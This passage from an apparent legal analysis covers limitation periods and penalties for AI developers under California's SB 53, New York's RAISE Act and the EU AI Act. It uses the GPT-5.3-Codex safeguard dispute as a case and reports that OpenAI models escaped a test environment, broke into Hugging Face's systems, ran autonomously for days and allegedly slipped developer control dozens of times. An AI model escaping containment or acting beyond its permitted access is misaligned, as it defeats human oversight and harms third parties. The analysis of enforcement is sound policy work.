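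Musk's arguments undermined each other, because he had to show that OpenAI's for-profit structure was a serious enough departure from its promises to betray him, but also that it had looked harmless until 2023, so that he had sued in time. Courthouse News reported his testimony that he had become "uncomfortable by degrees" with OpenAI's direction before he left the board in 2018. This is probably an honest description of how people experience gradual drift, but it also gave OpenAI evidence that he had been uneasy six years before he sued.

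Reassurance makes the problem worse because it gives people a reason to wait. If a company's chief executive falsely says that nothing has changed, the company should not benefit from the delay. This argument helps Musk for 2017, when the founders answered his ultimatum with direct assurances. It helps him less after September 2020, because by then he had said publicly that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. He should have looked into it rather than rely on a text message from the person he suspected.

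Musk could also have sued earlier, although probably with a weaker case. In March 2019, before Microsoft had invested, he would have been suing a company that said it put its mission ahead of investors' returns. Justice Ginsburg had raised the same problem with early claims in *Ledbetter*. But a lawsuit lets the claimant demand documents, which is how Musk's lawyers obtained the notes and the evidence about the assets. He was one of the richest people in the world and could easily have paid for an early suit that might fail.

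When a developer breaks a safety commitment gradually, it can be hard to know when to sue. Suppose an investor in an AI developer suspects in 2027 that the company has reduced the safety testing it promised in the investment contract. The company replies that its methods have become more efficient. If the investor sues at once, the case may fail for lack of evidence, but if the investor waits for a clearer sign, the time limit for suing may expire. The two sides could agree in writing to pause the time limit while the investor examines the test records. However, the developer has little reason to sign unless it expects a lawsuit otherwise, so the investor would do better to negotiate, before investing, a right to inspect the records.

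### The public and the attorneys general

Few people could have known as much about OpenAI as Musk did. He had been its co-chair, received its plans directly and had an employee on its board. In 2019 the public learned of the capped-profit company and Microsoft's first investment, but not of the private assurances the founders had given in 2017, so an ordinary reader of OpenAI's announcement would have had much less reason than Musk to think that the company was breaking a promise. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had more reason than an ordinary reader to think so. In an internal email in early 2018, he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans.

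Members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce a charitable trust, so their knowledge matters little in a case like this. California reserves the right to sue mostly for the attorney general, the trustees and people with a special interest in the trust, partly to protect charities from harassment by strangers. OpenAI argued that even donors could not sue, and that Musk had lost any such right by giving through intermediaries, mainly donor-advised funds. The sponsor of such a fund legally owns the money but normally follows the donor's advice on which charities should receive it. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January. If she had accepted either, Musk's charitable trust claim would have failed without any inquiry into when he knew.

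An attorney general is in a much better position than Musk was. The office can demand a charity's records before suing, and it can enforce the purposes in OpenAI's founding documents, so it would not have to prove that Musk attached conditions to his gifts. California also gives its attorney general ten years after a claim accrues to enforce a charitable trust. If that period began when the capped-profit company was announced, it ends on 11 March 2029. The verdict against Musk does not prevent an attorney general from suing.

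OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that two state attorneys general oversee the foundation. That oversight gives the public some protection when a donor sues too late, but only if the officials use it. An attorney general may prefer to negotiate conditions for a charity's next restructuring instead of litigating the last one, especially when the charity holds assets worth billions of dollars and a court order could reduce their value. A ten-year limit leaves time to do both, but the 2019 transfer would be much harder for a court to reverse in 2029 than it would have been in 2020.

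## California's SB 53 and the GPT-5.3-Codex release

SB 53, the California law that makes AI developers' safety frameworks enforceable, took effect on 1 January 2026. It sets no time limit for seeking penalties, so the state's attorney general probably has only one year to seek one from a developer that breaks its own framework, compared with ten years to enforce a charitable trust. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework.

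### What large developers must do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training such a model and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

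| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | ongoing, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification | within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | before or at deployment |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
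| Report a critical safety incident | within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | at all times |

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. The legislature set no thresholds itself. A company can also rewrite its framework at any time. It has 30 days to publish a material change, so it could work under the new text for a month before the public saw it.

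Transparency reports must summarise the company's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model in-house does not have to publish a report on it. It only has to send the confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones.

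The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe a violation happened, a developer may not stop them from reporting it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and share reports with directors every quarter. An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure contributed to the company's action against them. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Other employees who report violations have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

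### One year, three years or four

When a California statute sets no time limit for suing, the state's Code of Civil Procedure supplies one. Section 338(a) allows three years for a liability created by statute but excludes penalties. Section 340(b) allows one year for a statutory "forfeiture or penalty to the people of this state". SB 53's only remedy against a developer that breaks the duties in the table is a civil penalty, which the attorney general recovers for the state, so section 340(b) fits much better.

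The attorney general could argue for more time in two ways. First, some California appeals courts have declined to apply the one-year limit to penalties that a judge is free to refuse. That argument looks weak here because under SB 53 a violator "shall be subject to" a penalty, and the judge seems to have discretion only over the amount. Second, the attorney general could argue that the year should start when the state discovers the violation. California courts are more willing than federal courts to apply a discovery rule, but the legislature expressly gave agencies five years from discovery to seek penalties over hazardous waste and put nothing similar in SB 53. The text therefore favours one year from the violation, though SB 53 is too new for the question to be settled.

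A third route, California's unfair competition law, avoids the problem because it has a four-year limit for filing suit. It lets the attorney general treat a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. In 2000, the Supreme Court of California held that the four years apply even when the underlying law has a shorter limit. The legislature also stated in SB 53 that the act does not restrict remedies under existing law. The disadvantage is a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, although a court can also order the company to stop.

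| Type of claim | Probable time limit | Last day to sue over an event on 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 penalty | one year | 5 February 2027 |
| Employee's suit for damages over retaliation | three years | 5 February 2029 |
| Unfair competition | four years | 5 February 2030 |

An employee who loses a job for reporting a violation would therefore have three times as long to sue as the state has to seek a penalty for the violation itself. In the example of the developer that promised 12 weeks of testing, the regulator learned of the six short tests 14 months after the last one, so the one-year limit would have barred a suit over any of them, even one filed that day.

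A short time limit is defensible when the violation is public. If a required report is missing on the day of a release, the attorney general does not need four years to discover it. But SB 53 also covers what companies do internally, and the state may need most of a year just to obtain the records.

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires companies to publish frameworks and follow them, according to Gallagher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. New York generally allows three years to sue for a statutory penalty but gives its attorney general six years for cases about repeated or persistent illegality. The rising penalty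 and the six-year limit make New York's rules better suited than California's to violations that accumulate gradually.

### The disputed line in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. For cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. A table lists the risk in one column and the required safeguards in the next.

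The safeguards column has four entries for a High cybersecurity model. One requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developer or works against it, and the only condition is that they are "for large-scale internal deployment". But according to the risk column, a High cybersecurity model could evade OpenAI's controls and undermine its other safety work "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to cause severe harm.

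OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI classified as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of OpenAI's warning tests. In the card's introduction, OpenAI said it was "activating the associated safeguards".

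Much later in the card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Readers could take it to mean that every High cybersecurity model needed misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use. OpenAI wrote that it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and promised to clarify this in future versions. It was already monitoring its internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

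The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally and concluded that OpenAI had broken its framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the group also argued OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said of the wording, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

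The table gives OpenAI's reading some support. The column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so a reader could match each safeguard to a risk beside it, and the only risk there that clearly involves misalignment is the one that depends on long-range autonomy. OpenAI also requires no misalignment safeguards for a model that is High only in biology, where the table does not mention misalignment risk.

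The Midas Project still has the stronger argument about the text. The entry already has one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could easily have added a second. A company might also reasonably want the safeguard before it knows whether a model is autonomous, especially if it cannot measure autonomy well. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes.

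The evidence on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy was mixed. OpenAI told Nolan that the substitute tests and its internal experts' judgment showed it did not. Irregular, an outside security firm, tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI wrote that its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The model may have fallen short of OpenAI's demanding definition, but the public evidence is not enough to tell.

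Under SB 53, a misleading statement about compliance is not a violation if it was reasonable and the company made it in good faith, but the law has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI could therefore be liable even if it sincerely believed its own reading, although the judge would probably consider that sincerity when deciding how severe the violation was. OpenAI could object that penalising a company under an unclear rule is unfair, but this objection is weaker than usual because OpenAI wrote the rule.

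The attorney general would also have to show that SB 53 covers the Preparedness Framework. ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes to companies' policy pages, lists a separate OpenAI document called the Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI relies on that document for California, as Anthropic relies on its Frontier Compliance Framework, it could argue that the Preparedness Framework is only voluntary. The state could reply that the law defines a framework as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk, regardless of which document a company chooses. In its published reply in February, OpenAI discussed what the Preparedness Framework meant but did not address whether the law covered it.

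### The dispute over the "Critical" level

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

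A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition covered what had happened, but acknowledged that the flaws the models used might not have been serious enough. One break-in also doesn't show that a model could defeat "many" systems. The experts' case was stronger under the second test, which doesn't require a range of flaws, though people could still disagree about how new the attack was. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the definition, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers.

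The incident also made OpenAI's February defence harder to use for any later model. Johnston pointed out that the models had operated on their own for days, which looks like the long-range autonomy that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. If so, and if OpenAI was using the models internally on a large scale, they needed misalignment safeguards even on OpenAI's narrow reading.

OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that a different model, Astra, might be at the Critical level, a view it had reached on 7 August. It had paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned run of that type. Smaller runs continued, and some work on Astra went ahead under stricter security.

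OpenAI could argue that it complied with the framework, either because "may meet" the threshold is not the same as meeting it, or because its new security rules were the safeguards the framework told it to specify. The first argument fits badly with its decision in February to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. If it had been equally cautious about Astra, the duty to halt would have applied from 7 August. The second argument depends on whether the new rules meet a Critical standard, which the 2025 framework left for OpenAI to write.

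### What officials have done

In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. The office was then building its own expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). It has not announced any finding about the February release.

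The July incident drew a faster response. On 3 August, 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August. California opened a formal investigation that month and served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

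California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed signs that its models had escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

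The first page of the complaint cites the unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can still rest on a violation of SB 53, and both laws give the state more time to sue. The state has four years to bring an unfair competition claim, and under California's civil code no lapse of time can legalise a public nuisance that obstructs a public right. The state sued four months after the attack, so it did not need the extra time for that incident, but it may need it for earlier conduct.

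The news site Mission Local reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face incident fell below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer could therefore lose control of its models many times without having to report any of the incidents.

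### Counting the violations

SB 53 sets the maximum penalty "per violation" but does not define what counts as one violation. Each missing transparency report, unreported incident or false statement is probably one violation, but failures to comply with a framework are harder to count.

Suppose a court accepted the Midas Project's reading and found that OpenAI had used GPT-5.3-Codex internally without the required safeguards for 60 days. The maximum penalty would be $1 million if the court counted one violation for the model, or $60 million if it counted one for each day. The court could also count each missing safeguard as a separate violation, but the allegation concerns only one safeguard.

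The text of SB 53 favours the lower figure. California's legislature wrote "each day" into its penalties for water pollution and hazardous waste, and could have done the same in SB 53. Nolan reported that the penalty could depend on how long a violation lasted, but the law mentions only severity. A court might treat a long violation as more severe without treating it as several violations. In favour of the higher figure, the legislature told courts to interpret SB 53 liberally, and a duty to "comply with" a framework doesn't end on the day of a release.

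The answer may depend on the framework's wording. OpenAI's entry requires safeguards *for* large-scale internal deployment, which sounds more like a continuing duty than a one-time one. This distinction also affects the time limit for suing. If the breach was a single event on 5 February 2026, the state has until 5 February 2027. If each day was a new breach, it could sue in June 2027 over any days since June 2026 on which OpenAI still lacked the safeguards. The time limit might also have started running before the release, because the disputed duty concerns internal use, and OpenAI has not said when that became large-scale.

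False or misleading statements raise a different difficulty, because one statement can reach many people. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the Supreme Court of California counted violations of the state's consumer laws by the number of people who heard the false claims. At a maximum of $2,500 per violation, a company that made a false safety claim to 1,000 customers could owe $2.5 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the same method would allow a $1 billion penalty for one misleading sentence that 1,000 people read. A court would therefore almost certainly count statements instead of readers.

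How violations are counted matters because one penalty is small for these companies. Gallagher argues that $1 million does little to deter OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion when she wrote. The equivalent for someone worth $1 million would be about $1.40. A lawsuit could still make a developer produce records and explain its decisions under oath, which may deter it more than the penalty.

### When a narrow reading becomes the usual one

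The note in the system card is an example of drift by interpretation. OpenAI did not change the wording of its framework on 5 February, but the Midas Project reads the framework as requiring misalignment safeguards for a High cybersecurity model before that day, and OpenAI says such a model did not need them afterwards. If OpenAI now releases five more models on the same basis and nobody sues, would its reading become the correct one?

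Contract law offers some support for that idea. If one party repeatedly performs a contract in a certain way, and the other knows and does not object, courts give that history a lot of weight when interpreting the contract. A developer could argue that the state had accepted its reading in the same way.

The comparison is poor, however, because California did not negotiate OpenAI's framework and cannot amend it. Courts rarely treat officials' silence as binding on a government, and here the attorney general's office had said it could not comment. When a contract remains ambiguous, courts also tend to interpret it against the party that wrote it. A developer therefore should not be able to make a narrow reading correct by repeating it.

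The developer may still win in practice. The state probably loses its chance to seek an SB 53 penalty for each release after a year. If the state first objects at the sixth release, the developer can point to the five earlier ones as evidence of good faith, and a judge may set a low penalty. The attorney general could weaken that argument by writing to the developer after the first release to reject its reading. The letter would not extend the time limit, but it would make it hard for the developer to claim that the state had agreed.

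The 30-day rule for changes gives less protection than it seems to because developers have a reason to describe every narrowing of their commitments as a clarification. If OpenAI adds "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column, it could say that it was only clarifying duties that never changed. Calling the addition a material modification would suggest that the old text had required more, which would help anyone suing over GPT-5.3-Codex. A better test would be whether any model that needed a safeguard under a reasonable reading of the old text could do without it under the new one. By that test, the note was itself a material change, and OpenAI had until 7 March 2026 to publish a modified framework and a justification. It published the note and a reason for it, but in a document about one model, where someone reading only the framework would not find them.

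Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle this sort of dispute before a model comes out. A company that is unsure what its framework requires can decide for itself, release the model and explain later. Some flexibility is reasonable, since nobody can foresee every case when writing a framework. But OpenAI noticed the ambiguity before the release and could have applied the safeguard or amended the framework first.

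### Whether disclosure starts the clock

Disclosure affects the one-year limit only if a court applies a discovery rule, and even then the state might gain hardly any extra time to sue over GPT-5.3-Codex. On the day of the release, OpenAI published a system card with the model's High classification, the company's interpretation of its framework and the weaknesses of its monitoring. Anyone who compared the card with the framework had reason to investigate that day.

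The confidential filings are a harder case. Suppose a developer tells the Office of Emergency Services in a quarterly summary that it skipped a safeguard its framework requires. The attorney general, who enforces SB 53, may never see the summary. The law requires the office to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. It expressly allows the office to share incident reports with other state agencies, but has no similar provision for these summaries. The developer would argue that it told the state, and the attorney general would reply that the people who could sue did not know. The attorney general's answer seems fairer unless the office had shared the summary. *Gabelli* shows how reluctant courts can be to investigate what an agency knew, and here there would be two agencies.

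A whistleblower's report, by contrast, can go straight to the attorney general. If it describes a specific violation, it would probably start the limitations period under a discovery rule. That could be awkward for the attorney general, since suing early might reveal who made the report.

The public reports will come too late to help with the first violations. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must each produce an anonymized report every year, starting on 1 January 2027. If the time limit for seeking a penalty is one year, that is also the last day to seek one for a violation on the day SB 53 took effect.

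When a developer removes trade secrets or other sensitive details from a document it publishes under SB 53, it must keep the full version for five years. Under a one-year limit, the state could still use that version to prove what the developer had left out, but for most of those five years it could no longer seek a penalty under the law.

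## European time limits, from cartels to AI models

California's attorney general probably has one year to seek a penalty under SB 53. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has five years to fine a developer under the AI Act. If a breach continues or recurs, the five years start only when the breach ends. The rule comes from competition law, where the Commission uses it against cartels that may have operated in secret for a decade or more.

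### How cartel law joins separate acts

Under Article 25 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission has five years to fine a company for price-fixing and similar infringements. The period normally starts on the day of the infringement, but for a "continuing or repeated" infringement it starts on the day the infringement ends.

A cartel can involve hundreds of meetings, so the end date depends on which of them count as one infringement. The standard rule comes from *Commission v. Anic Partecipazioni* (1999), in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a series of acts with the same purpose can form a "single and continuous infringement". Anic, an Italian chemicals company, had joined a cartel of companies that made the plastic polypropylene and met regularly for years to agree on target prices and share out sales. In a 2022 case about optical disc drives, the court added that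 each act in the series need not be an infringement by itself.

The Commission must prove that the acts were part of an overall plan with a common objective and that the company meant to contribute to it. It must also prove that the company knew what the other members were doing, or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk. The company is then responsible for what the others did while it took part. When a company acts alone, only the common plan matters much, because the company isn't being held responsible for anyone else's conduct.

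Judges look for a common plan by comparing the products, companies, staff, methods and territory involved. In 2007 the General Court, which hears these cases first, held that the plan's objective must be more specific than distorting competition. The case concerned choline chloride, an animal feed additive. North American and European producers had agreed to stay out of each other's markets, and the Europeans had also divided the European market among themselves. The Commission treated the two arrangements as one infringement, but the court separated them. The worldwide arrangement had ended in April 1994, and the Commission took its first step in May 1999, a few weeks too late to fine the European producers for that arrangement.

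Evidence of a cartel usually has gaps. The courts have set no maximum length for a gap, but they compare it with how often the cartel normally acted. In 2010, the General Court found that a British maker of copper tubes had dropped out of a cartel for 16 months, because that was far longer than the usual time between the members' contacts. If a company leaves and later rejoins the same plan, its infringement is "repeated" instead of "continuous". Trelleborg, which made hoses for loading oil tankers, took part in a cartel from 1986 to 2007, but the Commission could not prove that it did so between May 1997 and June 1999. The General Court ruled in 2013 that the Commission could still fine it for the years before the gap, though not for the gap itself.

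This favors regulators more than *Morgan* does, which gives each discrete act its own deadline. Critics think the Commission has used the concept to make companies liable for too much. Julian Joshua, a lawyer who once investigated cartels for the Commission, asked in the title of a 2009 article whether it had stretched the concept "beyond the limit of its logic". Almost any two agreements in the same industry share an objective if an official describes it broadly enough. A company that attended a few meetings may have to answer for a whole cartel, and Trelleborg had to defend itself over events from 20 years earlier. Courts sometimes reject the Commission's grouping, as in the choline chloride judgment.

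Companies sometimes want the Commission to treat their acts as a single infringement, because each competition infringement can bring a separate fine of up to 10% of a company's turnover. The German thread maker Amann & Söhne therefore argued that its two cartels were one infringement, but it lost in 2010.

The EU repeated the time limit almost word for word in Article 77 of the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms. That law is closer to AI regulation because it imposes continuing safety duties, such as requiring very large platforms to assess the risks of their services at least once a year.

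### Five years for AI developers, and at most ten

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the time limits for AI developers. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, including all the frontier developers on the European market.

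Article 10 gives the Commission five years from the day of the conduct to fine a developer. For "continuing or repeated conduct", the five years start on the day the conduct ends. The Commission has to finish its investigation and impose the fine within that time, whereas an American regulator usually only has to sue within its time limit.

The Commission can get more time by investigating, because any step in an investigation interrupts the limitation period and restarts it from zero. The regulation lists requests for information, requests for access to a model, invitations to a "structured dialogue" and the opening of proceedings. Interruptions cannot extend the total beyond ten years. If the developer challenges a decision in the Court of Justice, the period pauses during the case, and the ten-year cap moves back by the same amount of time. Under Article 11, the Commission has another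 five years to collect a fine once it is final.

Suppose the invented developer that promised 12 weeks of testing infringed the AI Act with each of its six short tests, from 1 July 2027 to 1 January 2030. The table shows when the Commission would lose the power to fine it.

| What the Commission does | First short test, as a separate breach | All six, as repeated conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until it imposes the fine | July 2032 | January 2035 |
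| Requests information once, on 1 June 2031 | June 2036 | June 2036 |
| Keeps taking steps less than five years apart | July 2037 | January 2040 |

Because the Commission sent a letter in June 2031, when even the first short test was less than five years old, it matters little whether the tests count as separate breaches or as repeated conduct. If the Commission had not written until March 2033, it would have been too late to act on the first two tests as separate breaches, but it could still have acted on all of them as repeated conduct.

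The regulation has no discovery rule. A developer can escape penalties by hiding a single breach for five years, but not by hiding a continuing one. The European Commission also did not define "continuing" or "repeated". Judges will probably borrow from competition law, but the comparison is loose because a cartel has a plan, while a developer may drift into violations without one. If a developer cut one test short because of a launch date and the next because an engineer had left, it could argue that these were two separate breaches.

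Developers could also object that the Commission can keep a case from expiring for ten years by writing to them occasionally. For continuing conduct, even those ten years presumably start only when the conduct ends, so they may never start for a developer that continues a practice it honestly believes is lawful. An early notice from the regulator would reduce this problem, as it would with daily penalties.

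### Access to models, closed cases and fines

The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the new regulation, the Commission can demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at every level available to the developer's own employees. It can also require the developer to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, so that the developer cannot learn which tests they ran.

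This access goes well beyond what the SEC could have asked of an investment fund in *Gabelli*, but it is better for finding dangerous behaviour than for reconstructing old decisions. With access to a model in 2031, the Commission can find out what the model can do, but it needs documents and truthful answers to establish how long the developer tested the model in 2027.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has infringed the Act.

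The Commission can also reopen a case it has closed. The regulation gives several possible reasons:

- the measures it requested have proved ineffective
- the developer has not kept commitments that the Commission made binding
- the decision to close the case relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information
- the risks from the model have changed significantly.

The second reason is the most useful against gradual drift. A developer under investigation can offer commitments, and once the Commission makes them binding, their text is a baseline that the developer cannot change alone. However, reopening a case may not give the Commission more time to fine the original conduct. The regulation makes no exception to the ten-year cap for reopened cases, so a case reopened in year 11 could probably lead to a fine only for later breaches.

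*Article 101* of the AI Act caps fines for these developers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The European Commission can fine a developer for infringing the Act, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure it requested.

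The percentage applies to turnover in the "preceding financial year". If that means the year before the fine, as it does in competition law, delay can raise the maximum fine for a fast-growing company. If a developer's turnover rose from €2 billion to €20 billion during an investigation, its maximum fine would rise from €60 million to €600 million.

To fine a developer, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently, which gives some protection to a company that followed a reasonable reading of an unclear duty. The Commission must also first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The length of an infringement affects the fine, but it does not raise the maximum as a daily penalty would. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

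### What developers tell the AI Office

The Commission can only investigate drift it has noticed, and much of its information will come through the Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act. They may also comply by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Breaking the code is not in itself a ground for a fine, but the Commission must consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets one.

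Commitment 1 of the code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers changes to safety frameworks. Measure 1.3 requires a changelog for every update, "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date. Under Measure 1.4, the developer must give the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. These duties address silent revisions because the AI Office would have every version, but they would not stop a company from weakening its framework.

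A changelog doesn't help if a developer keeps the wording of its framework but reads it more narrowly. Measure 1.3 requires the developer to assess at least once a year whether it has followed its framework, including any instances in which it has not. But a developer that believes its narrow reading is correct will report no departure. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, an open letter to EU leaders made a similar complaint, arguing that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

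Commitment 7 requires developers to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. Officials can use these reports to compare testing from one release to the next.

Commitment 9, on serious incidents, gives a developer two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Developers must keep incident records for at least five years. That matches the basic time limit for fines but is half the ten-year cap, so a developer could lawfully destroy records while a fine was still possible.

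### Requests for information since August 2026

The AI Act's duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* adds that enforcement against models already on the market begins in 2027.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. The questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in French). The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

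In October, the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. Uuk reports that the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. Answers about the changes could help establish a baseline, because they would record each company's practice at a known date.

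As of 6 December, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic and had fined no developer under these rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

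It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as a test of that exemption. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is more plausible for a model the company had already released than for one it had never offered to anyone.

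Timing could cause another dispute. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission had the power to fine anyone, so it could argue that a fine for conduct that ended in July would be retroactive. The Commission could reply that the duties were already law, or it could avoid the argument by proving that a failure in OpenAI's risk assessment continued into August, when fines became possible.

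If the Commission can fine conduct from July 2026, its October request has probably restarted the five-year time limit, which would now end in October 2031. It is less clear whether the August requests had the same effect, because restarting the time limit requires a step in an investigation of particular conduct, and a questionnaire to more than 30 companies may be too general. If a general questionnaire were enough, the Commission could restart the time limit for an entire industry every few years without suspecting any company of a violation.

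The AI Office may need the time. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter had endorsed a proposal for 100 staff in the safety unit alone.

### Breaches that exist only in the aggregate

Competition law treats acts that share a plan as a single infringement. International law does not require a shared plan for a series of actions or omissions "defined in aggregate as wrongful". This rule is in Article 15 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The commission's examples include genocide, apartheid and systematic racial discrimination.

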